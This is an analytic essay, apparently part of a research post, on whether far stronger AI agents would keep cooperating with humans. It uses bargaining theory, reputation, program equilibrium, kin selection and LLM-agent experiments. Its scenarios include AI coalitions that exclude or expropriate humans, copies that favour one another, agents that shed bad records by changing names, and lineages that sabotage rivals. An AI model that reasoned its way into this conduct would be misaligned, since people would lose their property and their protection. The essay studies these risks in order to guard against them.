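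Vulnerability is another of Hart's facts. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and Hart observed that if people became equally safe from each other, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. An AI agent with backup copies in several data centres would be roughly that safe from any one person, who would still be vulnerable to the agent.

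David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), treated morality as a kind of bargain. If everybody pursues their own interest, they may all end up worse off than they need to be, so rational people would agree to limits on what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that reason requires people to keep such an agreement where it is "both possible and beneficial". Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, reports critics' long-standing objection that this leaves out people who have so little to offer that nobody gains by contracting with them. In the game, this is the case where b is no larger than c.

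Gauthier addressed the threat of force by arguing that a fair starting point for bargaining excludes gains that one party makes by leaving another worse off. This amounts to removing seizure from o and counting only what the agent could achieve by itself. It is an attractive standard of fairness, but to predict that competing AI agents would follow it, we need some reason for the strong to accept it. Even an agent that accepted it could replace people with something cheaper.

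### An experiment with unequal players

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues calculated how unequal players can be before reciprocity breaks down, then tested their predictions on people. In their game, each player receives tokens every round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply each contribution by the contributor's productivity and share the result equally among the players. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8.

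They proved that for any given chance of another round, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player's share of the endowments passes a certain limit, because the others no longer have enough to withhold. In the two-player game with equal productivity, a 0.25 chance of another round is enough for full cooperation when the endowments are equal. The chance has to be 0.75 when one player has three-quarters of the total, and no chance below 1 is enough when one player has four-fifths.

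Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and put them in pairs. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. The players knew each other's endowment and productivity and saw each other's contributions after every round. The table gives results for the 203 pairs that finished. The two payoff columns are calculated from the rules and show what the richer player would earn per round, or what either player would earn where the endowments were equal.

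| Endowments | Productivities | Payoff if both give everything | Payoff if neither gives | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 50 | 72.2% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 75 | 49.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 50 | 72.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 75 | 73.5% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 72.5 | 75 | 45.5% |

Contributions were low in the two conditions where the richer player had little or nothing to gain from full cooperation. With endowments of 75 and 25 and equal productivity, the richer player would lose only 5 tokens a round if cooperation collapsed, while the poorer player would lose 55. When the richer player was also less productive, it earned less from full cooperation than it could have alone, so full cooperation would not be worthwhile for it however many rounds followed.

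Cooperation continued in that last condition, but on different terms. In about one in eight rounds, both players put in 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. This paid the richer player 90 tokens and the poorer player 40. The poorer player could hardly refuse, since going without the partner would have paid 25. Over the whole experiment, the richer players in this condition averaged 79.5 tokens a round and the poorer ones 43.5, even though the poorer players were more productive and contributed a larger share of their tokens.

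The results were more encouraging when the richer player was also more productive. These pairs contributed as much as pairs of equals and produced the largest gains of all. AI agents may well be both richer and more productive than people, so this might seem the right comparison.

However, it worked because the richer player gave up so little. At a productivity of 1.9, each token returns 0.95 to the person who contributed it, so that player loses only a twentieth of a token. Very capable AI agents might likewise give up little by helping people. If an agent gives up 0.01 to help and gets back 0.05, the threshold is still 0.2 as long as the outside payoff is zero. This is a fair point in favour of the optimists, because a small b does not rule out cooperation if c is also small. But an agent would probably also lose less by going without people, and what matters is the ratio of c to m. Advice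 might come to take an AI agent almost no effort to give, but giving up land or electricity would still be a sacrifice, since a more capable agent would also have more valuable uses for them.

The rules of the experiment also protected the weaker player in ways that AI agents might not. Players received an endowment every round that nobody could take, and they shared the pool equally, whatever they had put in. In one three-player calculation, Hauser and colleagues found that cooperation could work even when the least productive player had no endowment, and that player still received a third of the pool. People who had nothing to contribute could do well under such a rule, but somebody would have to enforce it. The players in the experiment were also human, the richer one had only three times as much as the poorer one, and there was no selection among them.

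### Comparative advantage and Joe's workshop

Hall argued that humans could still trade with much stronger AIs because of comparative advantage. In his example, a skilled worker makes eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, Joe makes one of either, and both gain if they trade. The example correctly shows that someone who is worse at everything can still have something to offer, but it doesn't establish how much Joe earns.

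In an hour, the skilled worker can make either eight widgets or four doohickeys, so the worker will give at most two widgets for a doohickey. Joe will accept no less than one, so he can earn between 8 and 16 widgets in an eight-hour day. These limits stay the same even if the worker becomes a hundred times faster at both jobs. Trade leaves Joe better off than he would be without it, but he may not earn enough to live on. If his food and rent cost 20 widgets a day, for example, no price the worker would accept can cover them.

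A faster worker also has less reason to trade with Joe. The swap saves Hall's worker half an hour, but if the worker were a hundred times faster, it would save only 18 seconds. If it took a minute to give Joe the order and check what he sends back, the worker would do better without him. The gains disappear if the worker instead gets faster only at making doohickeys and can make eight an hour, because the worker and Joe then each give up one widget to make a doohickey.

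The example depends on the worker's time being scarce. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. An AI agent that needs help can run another copy of itself, if it has the hardware and electricity. The scarce resources are then chips, energy and land, and people also need energy and land.

Suppose Joe rents his workshop. He makes one widget an hour there, and a copy of the skilled worker would make eight, so the copy can offer the landlord several times what Joe can pay. Joe loses his workshop without anyone breaking the law. But if he owns it, he can rent it to the copy and live better than he did by working.

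This supports Hall's conclusion better than his own argument does. Even if human labour became worthless, people who owned land, shares or data centres could still live well on the rent. But their safety would depend on keeping that property, and the law of comparative advantage assumes that they would keep it. The law compares trading with not trading when each side keeps what it has, so it doesn't show that a stronger party would do better to pay rent for property than to take it.

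### Whether the weak can restrain the strong

People already live among others who could easily rob them, but law and alliances mostly prevent it. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm used the term "reverse dominance hierarchies" for groups whose members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Hendrycks contrasts this with capuchin monkeys, among whom the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Some humans would like to dominate others this way too, but weapons let a small person defeat a large one, and several people can combine against a bully.

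A coalition makes taking from its members harder. If robbing one member means fighting all of them, m rises for everybody, including the weakest. No two members need to be equal in strength, as long as nobody is stronger than the rest combined. This is a much weaker condition than the degree of equality Hume seems to require.

Hendrycks proposes something similar for AI. Many AI agents with different goals would join with people to stop any single agent from seizing control. He calls this group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective power that keeps the peace. He wants developers to build the technical means for this early, and cites the internet as a warning. Its designers made it for academics without much thought for security, and decades of patches have not fully fixed it.

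Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan is useless against an agent stronger than all the others together, and that power tends to concentrate. Weapons help a weaker party only if they can hurt the stronger one, and AI agents may have few weak points. It would also be catastrophic if AI agents coordinated against humans. Hendrycks therefore wants to keep the Leviathan dependent on people, though he doubts that people could offer advanced AIs much.

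In the groups Boehm describes, the people who restrain a bully are the same people the coalition protects. An AI coalition could restrain every would-be tyrant among its members without protecting humans, so something else would have to lead it to include them.

A coalition of AIs might include humans because it needs their strength. Suppose that five AI blocs each hold 19 per cent of all power, humans hold 5 per cent, and a coalition needs more than half to get its way. Any three blocs have 57 per cent without humans, while two blocs have only 43 per cent even with them. Human support never changes the outcome, so no bloc has a reason to give humans anything. Now suppose that four AI blocs hold 30, 25, 25 and 15 per cent, and humans still hold 5. The two blocs with 25 per cent each have exactly half between them, so human support would give them a majority. Humans are equally strong in both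 cases, but only in the second does an AI bloc have a reason to seek their support, and that reason could disappear if the balance among the AIs changes.

Weaker AI agents may be better allies for humans, because they too need protection from stronger ones. An agent that depends on courts to enforce its contracts could lose if those courts let the strong take from the weak, because it may later be the weaker party. A general rule against seizure would protect humans too.

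A coalition might be able to expel humans without alarming its AI members. If it expelled its weakest AI agent, the next weakest would have good reason to worry, but expelling humans need not worry any AI agent, because each knows that it is not human. Expelling humans would be more dangerous for the coalition if human and AI property were hard to separate, for instance because people and AI agents held shares in the same companies and relied on the same ownership records. An attack on human claims would then cast doubt on everyone's. That is a reason to build such ties while people can still insist on them, though a coalition strong enough to rewrite the rules could also separate the property.

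The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Charles Mills and Carole Pateman reinterpreted the social contract as a historical agreement to set up and maintain white supremacy and male dominance. On this reading, the members could keep their agreements with one another and still exclude everyone else, and their cooperation made the domination possible. Likewise, AI agents that cooperated well with each other might find it easier to take from people than any of them would alone.

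Hume noticed one way the weaker party can escape such an arrangement. He wrote that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. He attributed this to their charm, and he overstated the rights women had in 1751. Still, members of the stronger side had ties to individuals on the weaker side that they valued more than their solidarity with each other.

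For people, the equivalent would be AI agents that took their side against other AIs. An agent might do so because people still had something to offer in return, but then its loyalty would again depend on what they could offer, and a rival coalition could offer more. Or it might do so because it cared what happened to them. Such an agent would be very valuable to people with little power, but reciprocity between unequal parties does not explain why it would care.

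## Reputation and the audience that matters

People with little power can't make a much stronger agent treat them well by withholding their own help, but other parties might be able to. A tourist who eats at a restaurant once can't punish it for a bad meal by staying away, but her review can drive off dozens of customers. Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for cases where helping someone benefits the helper because third parties learn of it and treat the helper better. Reputation could therefore, in principle, protect people who have nothing to offer an AI agent.

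### How a good record pays for itself

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed how selection could favour helping among players who will probably never meet again. In their model, a donor can give up c so that a randomly chosen recipient gains b. Helping raises the donor's "image score" by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player helps only recipients whose score reaches a certain minimum. In one simulation, 100 players with different minimums averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone with a score of zero or more.

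Nowak and Sigmund then simplified the model to find out how widely a record has to spread. A player is now in good standing if it helped the last time it was a donor, and in bad standing if it refused. A donor knows the recipient's standing with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Suppose everyone else helps only recipients they believe to be in good standing. A player that refuses saves c, but when it next needs help, there is a chance q that the donor knows about the refusal and withholds b. Over a long series of rounds, helping therefore pays when

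q × b ≥ c, or q ≥ c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the chance q that a donor knows the record has to be at least 0.2. Direct reciprocity has the same threshold, c/b, for the chance of another meeting. A short life makes the condition harder to meet, because a player may not live long enough to be rewarded. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is about 1.7 when q is 0.8 and 9 when q is 0.25.

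Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups if only a few members see each act. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, but only 18 per cent in groups of 100. AI agents might avoid this problem by reading a shared log.

### Judging an agent that refuses to help

Image scoring is flawed because a player loses a point for refusing to help a cheat, which makes its record look like a cheat's. Players that help everyone keep a perfect score, and nothing selects against them while cheats are rare. In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, these indiscriminate helpers spread by chance, cheats came back to exploit them, and cooperation collapsed until more discriminating players took over again.

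A better rule would also ask whom the donor refused. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* compares four common rules. All four approve of helping a recipient in good standing and disapprove of refusing one. They differ in how they judge a donor who meets a recipient in bad standing:

| Rule | Donor helps the bad recipient | Donor refuses the bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
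| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated selection both within and between groups, and stern judging emerged. Theorists have found eight rules, known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable even when players make mistakes. All eight treat refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation as justified.

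People seem to judge in roughly this way. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate imaginary donors from 0 to 100. Donors who had refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who had refused a bad one. But when asked whom they would give money to, participants preferred donors who had refused a good recipient to those who had refused a bad one, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

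None of these rules determines what standing humans have. If AI agents regarded humans as being in bad standing, an agent that helped them would get a bad reputation under stern judging. And if the records covered only dealings between AIs, an agent could mistreat people without any effect on its reputation.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment that combined reputation with selection. Twelve agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource, alternated between donor and recipient for twelve rounds. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, and none knew how long the game would last. A donor could see what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the recipient's last turn as donor. It could also see what the beneficiary of that gift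 had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. At the end, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. The experiment ran for ten generations.

Average wealth, which grows only if agents give, rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Claude's cooperation took off in only three of its five runs. The first generation had given away between 50 and 54 per cent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Claude's cooperation also grew less when Vallinder and Hughes cut the visible record from three steps to one.

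Selection may not have caused that growth. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so donations might have risen even if Vallinder and Hughes had chosen the survivors at random. They acknowledged this possibility but did not test it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) raised the same point in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and included a random-selection control in their own experiment, in which agents earned money by doing arithmetic. In a market that rewarded accuracy, the share of correct answers rose from 37 to 94 per cent, but it also rose from 38 to 67 per cent when the researchers removed and copied agents at random. With only ten runs, that second rise could have been chance, but it shows how far a population might drift without selection. The donor game needs the same control before anyone can attribute Claude's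 generosity to selection.

There is better evidence that reputation changes what agents do. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game in which no pair met twice, and told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In one version, recipients could post public messages about how donors had treated them. The four reasoning models tested never helped without these messages, but helped in 69, 73, 98 and 100 per cent of cases with them. The agents gradually stopped helping a player that always refused. Most models also did better than a pair of cheats who praised each other and slandered everyone else. However, when the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with the messages, as the theory predicts.

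An agent with real concern for its partners would have helped at least sometimes when nobody could report on it. The reasoning models never did, although this may reflect their instructions more than their character. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time when they had no information about reputation, compared with 20 per cent for non-reasoning models. The reasoning models also responded more strongly to a partner's reputation when they could see it.

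The form of the record matters too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation fell sharply. This may partly explain why reputation worked less well than repetition for the agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested, since those agents saw records of past moves without anyone's judgment of them.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that gossip experiments of this kind start with models that can already reason about social life. The experiments therefore show what gossip adds for capable agents, but they are little evidence of whether selection would produce reputation from scratch. This is a minor objection to the argument about AI, because agents trained on human writing would start with that ability.

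### How many partners have to care

In these donation games, the agents that were refused help belonged to the same population as the agents that later decided whom to help. A person whom an AI agent mistreats may have no such connection to the agent's future partners. Those partners might hear about the mistreatment and deal with the agent as before.

Suppose an AI agent gives up c by treating people well, and gets b from each dealing with a partner it needs. A share h of those partners care how it treats people, and each of them knows its record with probability q. Treating people well then pays when

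h × q × b ≥ c

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.8, this gives 4h ≥ 1, so at least a quarter of the partners have to care. This simplified illustration assumes that each act of mistreatment risks one refusal, that all partners are equally valuable, and that the agent can't replace a partner who turns it away.

The condition does not depend on what the mistreated person has to offer. The value b comes from the agent's other partners, so a person with nothing to trade is as well protected as a rich one. Similarly, clothing companies worry about how their suppliers treat workers because customers who will never meet those workers may object.

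However, the protection weakens quickly if the agent can try another partner after a refusal, because it then loses b only when every partner turns it away. With n partners to try, each equally likely to refuse, the condition becomes (h × q)ⁿ × b ≥ c.

| Situation | Share of partners who have to care |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.25 |
| Caring partners know the record only 40% of the time | 0.5 |
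| The agent can try a second partner | 0.56 |
| The agent can try a second and a third | 0.73 |
| Treating people well costs 4 instead of 1 | 1 |

Suppose all of the agent's human partners care and none of its AI partners do, so that h is the human share. An agent that gets half of what it needs from people is well above the one-quarter threshold. If people supply only a tenth, about 17 per cent of its AI partners also have to care to reach the threshold, and if people supply nothing, 25 per cent do. So people could be safe even if most AIs were indifferent to them, but as AIs come to deal mainly with each other, something has to make a substantial minority of them care.

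These AI partners may themselves depend on people. An agent that buys supplies for a hospital might avoid a seller known for cheating patients, because otherwise the hospital would lose patients. Human buyers who choose among AI products could start many such chains of dependence. But each chain has to end with people whose business someone still needs, so it would weaken along with the rest of human bargaining power.

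AI partners might also take cheating a human as a sign that an agent would cheat them too. If agents behave consistently, this is a good reason for AI partners to care how an agent treats humans. But an agent can treat humans and AIs differently, just as people treat other species differently from humans. Few people would refuse to lend money to a fisherman because of what he does to fish. If agents that exploit people had perfect records of honesty with other AIs, an AI looking only for a reliable partner would have no reason to avoid them.

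AI agents might also share a rule of condemning any agent that harms people. An AI that enforces the rule by refusing to deal with a useful trading partner gives up b − c, or 4 in the example, so it would do better to let others punish offenders. Stern judging solves this problem because agents also condemn anyone who helps an offender. An AI would then treat people well and refuse to deal with offenders, both to stay in good standing.

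Stern judging would work equally well among AIs whose records left out how they treated people. They would still help each other and punish cheats, and each would save the effort of treating people well. Reputation could even be used against people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different companies might cooperate to fix prices. If a group of AI sellers did so, an agent that offered customers a fair price would get a bad reputation.

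### Would AI agents punish harm to outsiders?

Research on humans gives no clear precedent for whether concern for reputation benefits outsiders. Tateishi and Imada describe one experiment in which a picture of watching eyes made people more generous to members of their own group but not to outsiders. In several other experiments they describe, concern for reputation increased cooperation with both. In their own experiment, whether a recipient deserved help affected ratings of donors who helped more strongly when donor and recipient both belonged to the rater's group. They found no such difference for donors who refused to help.

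Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how language-model agents treat outsiders, though only in all-AI societies. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points for ten rounds. In some versions, Chen replaced these rounds with a scripted history. Each agent then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group.

The agents mostly copied what they had seen. When they had seen each group favour itself, they favoured their own group. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave its own group about 9 points more than the other. When they had seen everyone share equally, this favouritism almost disappeared. When their own group had favoured the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models that Chen tested did the same. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception. It copied generosity towards the other group but showed little favouritism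 towards its own.

Such habits can sustain themselves. GPT-6 Astra nearly always divided points equally when it played with copies of itself, so it encountered almost no other behaviour. After reading a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. An early convention of treating people well, or of ignoring them, might therefore last because newcomers would copy it.

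Chen also found that a good record can outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider. But the outsider had been generous to the agent itself, so this result does not show that the agent would defend an outsider who had done nothing for it.

The results on punishment are more relevant. After a member of their own group was caught cheating, agents based on 14 of the 15 models almost always gave up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. But when the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, 42 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for o3. If AI agents behaved like this towards one that had harmed a person, its punishment would depend on whether the other AIs excused it.

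*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) included humans, but only as descriptions given to the agents. The 64 agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AIs. This bias vanished when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, but it could persist if the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a norm of restraint towards people from their training data.

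If so, h may start out well above zero, which is good news. But the agents in this experiment divided points between two others and gave up nothing themselves. Chen's work shows that such choices can be misleading. Among the models that strongly favoured their own group based on a label alone, the typical gap shrank from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. An agent that is fair to people when it has nothing to lose may not turn down a profitable partner for their sake. And if that restraint puts the agent at a disadvantage and nobody rewards it, selection would tend to remove it.

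### Agents that can change their names

Reputation also works only if an agent can't abandon its record. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a donor who knows nothing about a recipient assumes the best. A cheat that can freely take a new name can exploit this trust repeatedly.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when people were starting to trade with strangers on the internet. They showed that cooperation can survive if newcomers must accept poor treatment until they earn some trust. Honest newcomers suffer too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that where names are free and people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers immediately, but it would shut out those who couldn't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also proposed free identifiers that nobody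 could replace.

The problem is worse for AI agents. Suppose an agent saves $1 each time it mistreats someone, and can do this to a thousand people before its bad record deters others from dealing with it. A new name would have to cost at least $1,000 to remove the advantage of starting over, and a fee that high would keep out most honest agents. An operator can also run many copies under different names and have them vouch for each other. Zhu and colleagues tested their agents against two colluding liars, but a real operator might be able to run thousands.

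A permanent identifier is harder to design for software than for people, because software can be copied quickly. An identification scheme for AI agents would probably have to tie each instance to something scarcer than a name, such as a registered company responsible for it. The instance could carry a signed certificate stating its model version and operator, and other parties could refuse to deal with agents without one. Complaints would then stay attached to the operator after any change of name. Recording the model version would also let one instance's bad record count against the whole model lineage.

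Who can add to the record matters as much as what it is attached to. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the recipients themselves reported how donors had treated them. A person can do the same only if the registry accepts human complaints and AI agents consult it. Such an open registry would raise q, perhaps a great deal, but would not directly affect h, because AI partners that knew exactly which agents had harmed people could still decide that the harm was irrelevant to them.

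### Agents that read each other's code

AI agents may eventually have less need for reputation, because they could inspect each other directly. Suppose two programs play the donation game once, after reading each other's code. If both follow the rule "help if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise refuse", both help. Neither side can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the change and refuse. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, and it makes cooperation possible even in a single meeting between strangers.

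Comparing code word for word is fragile, since a single changed comment would end cooperation. A more flexible program could try to prove that the other will help, and help if it succeeds. Real agents are much harder to read than these examples. They run on neural networks with billions of numerical weights, and no one can yet reliably predict from the weights what a model will do. Each side would also need proof that the code it has read is the code the other is running.

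People can't offer AIs the same assurance. A person can't publish the workings of her brain, so an AI can't confirm that she will keep a promise. She could put her payment in an account controlled by a program the AI can read, which would release the money when the AI delivers. This would make her side of the bargain as reliable as an AI's, but it only helps if she has something to pay with.

If AIs could verify each other like this, they might stop consulting records of past behaviour and check only whether another AI's code would cooperate with them. A program that was honest with partners whose code it could read but cheated everyone else, including people, would pass this test.

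Readable code could also protect people if enough agents contained an instruction to refuse any partner whose code would mistreat humans. No offender could hide, so q would be 1, and in the original example the share of partners who have to care would fall from 25 to 20 per cent. But agents with this instruction would give up some profitable partners. Agents without it would therefore earn more and spread, unless other agents refused to deal with them.

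## Kinship, copies and competition between groups

When agents deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations, one that helps benefits because others later treat it better. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder gets nothing back. Selection can still favour stinging, because it protects relatives that carry the same inherited traits. Biologists call this kin selection. It could be unusually strong among AI agents, since thousands of them may be copies of one model.

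### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who later studied tit for tat with Axelrod, published the condition for kin selection in 1964. Helping spreads when

rb > c

Here b and c are the benefit and cost as before, and r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. For full siblings r is a half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost.

To see where the rule comes from, return to the population in which a fraction x of agents always help. When they met at random, helpers earned c less than non-helpers. Now suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. A helper then receives help with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a non-helper with probability (1 − r)x. The helper's average payoff minus the non-helper's is

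b[r + (1 − r)x] − c − b(1 − r)x = rb − c

With b = 5 and c = 1, helpers spread if r is above 0.2. Neither party has to remember anything or meet the other again.

Hamilton's rule has worked well outside biology. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that the rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve in robots, even though the experiment violated several of its usual assumptions, such as weak selection. The rule is harder to interpret when costs and benefits can't simply be added together, for instance when two agents each hold half of a password and neither half is useful alone. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examined a version that covers such cases and found that its cost term did not match the actual effect of changing an agent's behaviour.

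Relatedness is similarity above the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry identical copies of the trait, and Q̄ is the same probability for two randomly chosen members of the population. The values below are made up for illustration.

| Helper and recipient | Q | Q̄ | r |
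|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model, among many different models | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two agents with partly shared ancestry | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two agents no more alike than any other two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agents from rival lineages, when only two equally common ones exist | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Two agents can be 90 per cent likely to share a trait and still have a relatedness of zero, if any other two agents in the population are just as likely to share it. Help between them then goes to carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, so it doesn't change the trait's share of the population.

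### Why copies would help each other but not people

Copies have a relatedness r close to 1, so selection favours helping whenever the recipient's gain b exceeds the helper's loss c. An agent that gives up 1 so that a copy gains 1.1 helps its lineage, even if the two never meet again and nobody finds out. An instance could accept its own deletion if that allowed two other copies to run. Hendrycks expects selection to make AIs selfish, but cites ants as an exception. Copies of one model are more alike than the ants in a nest, so his conclusion seems too pessimistic about how AIs would treat each other.

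Copies can diverge, however, as operators retrain them and they accumulate different memories. The cells of a body descend from one cell and mostly cooperate, but mutations can make some of them divide uncontrollably and form a tumour. Similarly, a model variant that accepted help from its relatives but gave none could spread unless the others recognised it.

Copies do not automatically treat each other as kin either. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. They told the models either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. When both players were told to pursue the common good, all four models contributed less if they thought they faced themselves, by 0.4 to 2.8 points out of 10. When either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 was told to be selfish and the other was given only the rules, both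 contributed about 2 to 3 points more if they thought they faced themselves. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name, no difference exceeded 1.3 points. Kin selection has not shaped these models, so the experiment does not test Hamilton's rule, but it shows that telling a model it faces a copy can reduce cooperation as well as increase it.

The relatedness r between an AI agent and a human is about zero. In Hamilton's rule, rb is then zero however large the benefit b is, so kin selection would not favour an agent spending one cent to save a million lives. Those people would be better off, but their survival would not by itself produce more agents with the trait that saved them. If they responded by running more copies of the helpful agent, the trait would spread through their choice rather than through kin selection.

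If rival AIs learned from the same human writing, they are equally close to us culturally, so the resemblance gives none of them an advantage. This is true even if language models inherit our culture from that writing much as children do.

In a more interesting version of the objection, suppose an AI agent helps kind people, they write more as a result, and developers train later models on their writing. Those models may turn out kinder, in which case helping humans would have spread the trait that led the agent to help. This could make r greater than zero, but only if the people helped write more kindly than average and developers use their work. Helping everyone equally would not have this effect, and people who wrote nothing would get no protection.

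Recognising a trait directly can also raise r without common ancestry. *The inclusive fitness controversy* mentions "greenbeard" mechanisms, named after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. The programs that help only partners with identical code work the same way, and they also exclude humans.

### When groups compete

Natural selection can also favour helping when groups compete, because a group of helpers may outgrow a group of cheats. Nowak's *Five Rules* gives a condition for this. In his model, players help only members of their own group, and their offspring stay in it. A group that reaches its maximum size n can split in two, and another group then dies out, so the number of groups stays at m. Non-helpers do better within each mixed group, but groups with more helpers grow faster and split more often. If selection is weak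 and groups rarely split, helping spreads when

b/c > 1 + n/m

With 20 groups of at most 10 members, b has to be more than 1.5 times c, so help with a b of 5 and a c of 1 spreads easily. With five groups of up to 1,000 members, b has to be more than 201 times c. The second case looks more like an industry with a few large AI companies, each running thousands of agents. The condition is even harder to meet if members move between groups, because non-helpers can then invade groups of helpers.

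But a company can avoid this difficulty by controlling which agents it copies. If all its agents are copies of one model, no selfish variant can spread inside the company, and competition takes place only between companies. So AI agents might become very good at working for their group. Whether this would produce concern for humans depends on whether humans would be part of such groups and whether the group would do better by treating them well.

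*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how slower-growing bacteria can survive in a group. Researchers filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red bacteria and faster-growing green bacteria. Every 48 hours, they discarded half the wells and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which wells to keep at random, green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to yellow, meaning an even mixture, the red bacteria survived too. The red bacteria needed both competition between groups and a selection criterion that favored groups containing them.

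The market would have to supply that criterion for a firm of people and AI agents. Suppose a firm with no people earns 100. A second firm spends 5 on treating its human members well, and they add 8 through their work and judgment, so it earns 103 and grows at the first firm's expense. If AI improves until people add only 3, the second firm earns 98 and shrinks instead. Group competition therefore favours caring for human members only while groups with humans outcompete groups without them.

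Even then, it may not favour treating them well. If a third firm spent only 1 on its people and they still added 8, it would earn 107 and beat both others. The caring firm can win only if people treated badly contribute much less, perhaps because they leave or stop trying.

States may need people for longer than firms do, as soldiers, taxpayers or voters. A state could also require every firm to have human owners or employees, which would do for people roughly what the researchers did for the red bacteria. But states compete too, and one that imposed this rule alone would be at a disadvantage.

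### Loyalty to a group and hostility to outsiders

Success in such competition is relative, so a group can gain by weakening a rival as well as by helping its own members. The relatedness formula covers this case. If there are only two equally common lineages, r between them is −1. When an agent gives up 1 to make a rival lose 3, c is 1 and b is −3, so rb is 3, which exceeds c, and selection favours the attack. With ten equally common lineages, r is only −0.11, and the rival would have to lose more than 9 because the other eight lineages also benefit from its loss. Selection would therefore favour sabotage more strongly in an industry with two dominant model families than in one with ten.

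People are not one of the competing lineages, so AI agents have zero relatedness to them, which implies indifference rather than hostility. Kin selection gives an AI agent no reason to sacrifice anything to hurt people, although it might still gain by taking their property. Competition between groups is more dangerous than kin selection for people in a rival group. One state's AI agents could defend its citizens devotedly and attack another state's, much as human armies do.

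Language models have already picked up some of this behaviour from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some that developers had trained further to follow instructions or match people's preferences, favoured their own group and disparaged others. Wang and colleagues found favouritism between groups of AI agents at all three exchange rates they tested between one group's gain and the other's loss. If AI agents are prone to group loyalty, it matters a great deal whether they draw the boundary between firms or between AIs and humans.

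### Do language models favour AI?

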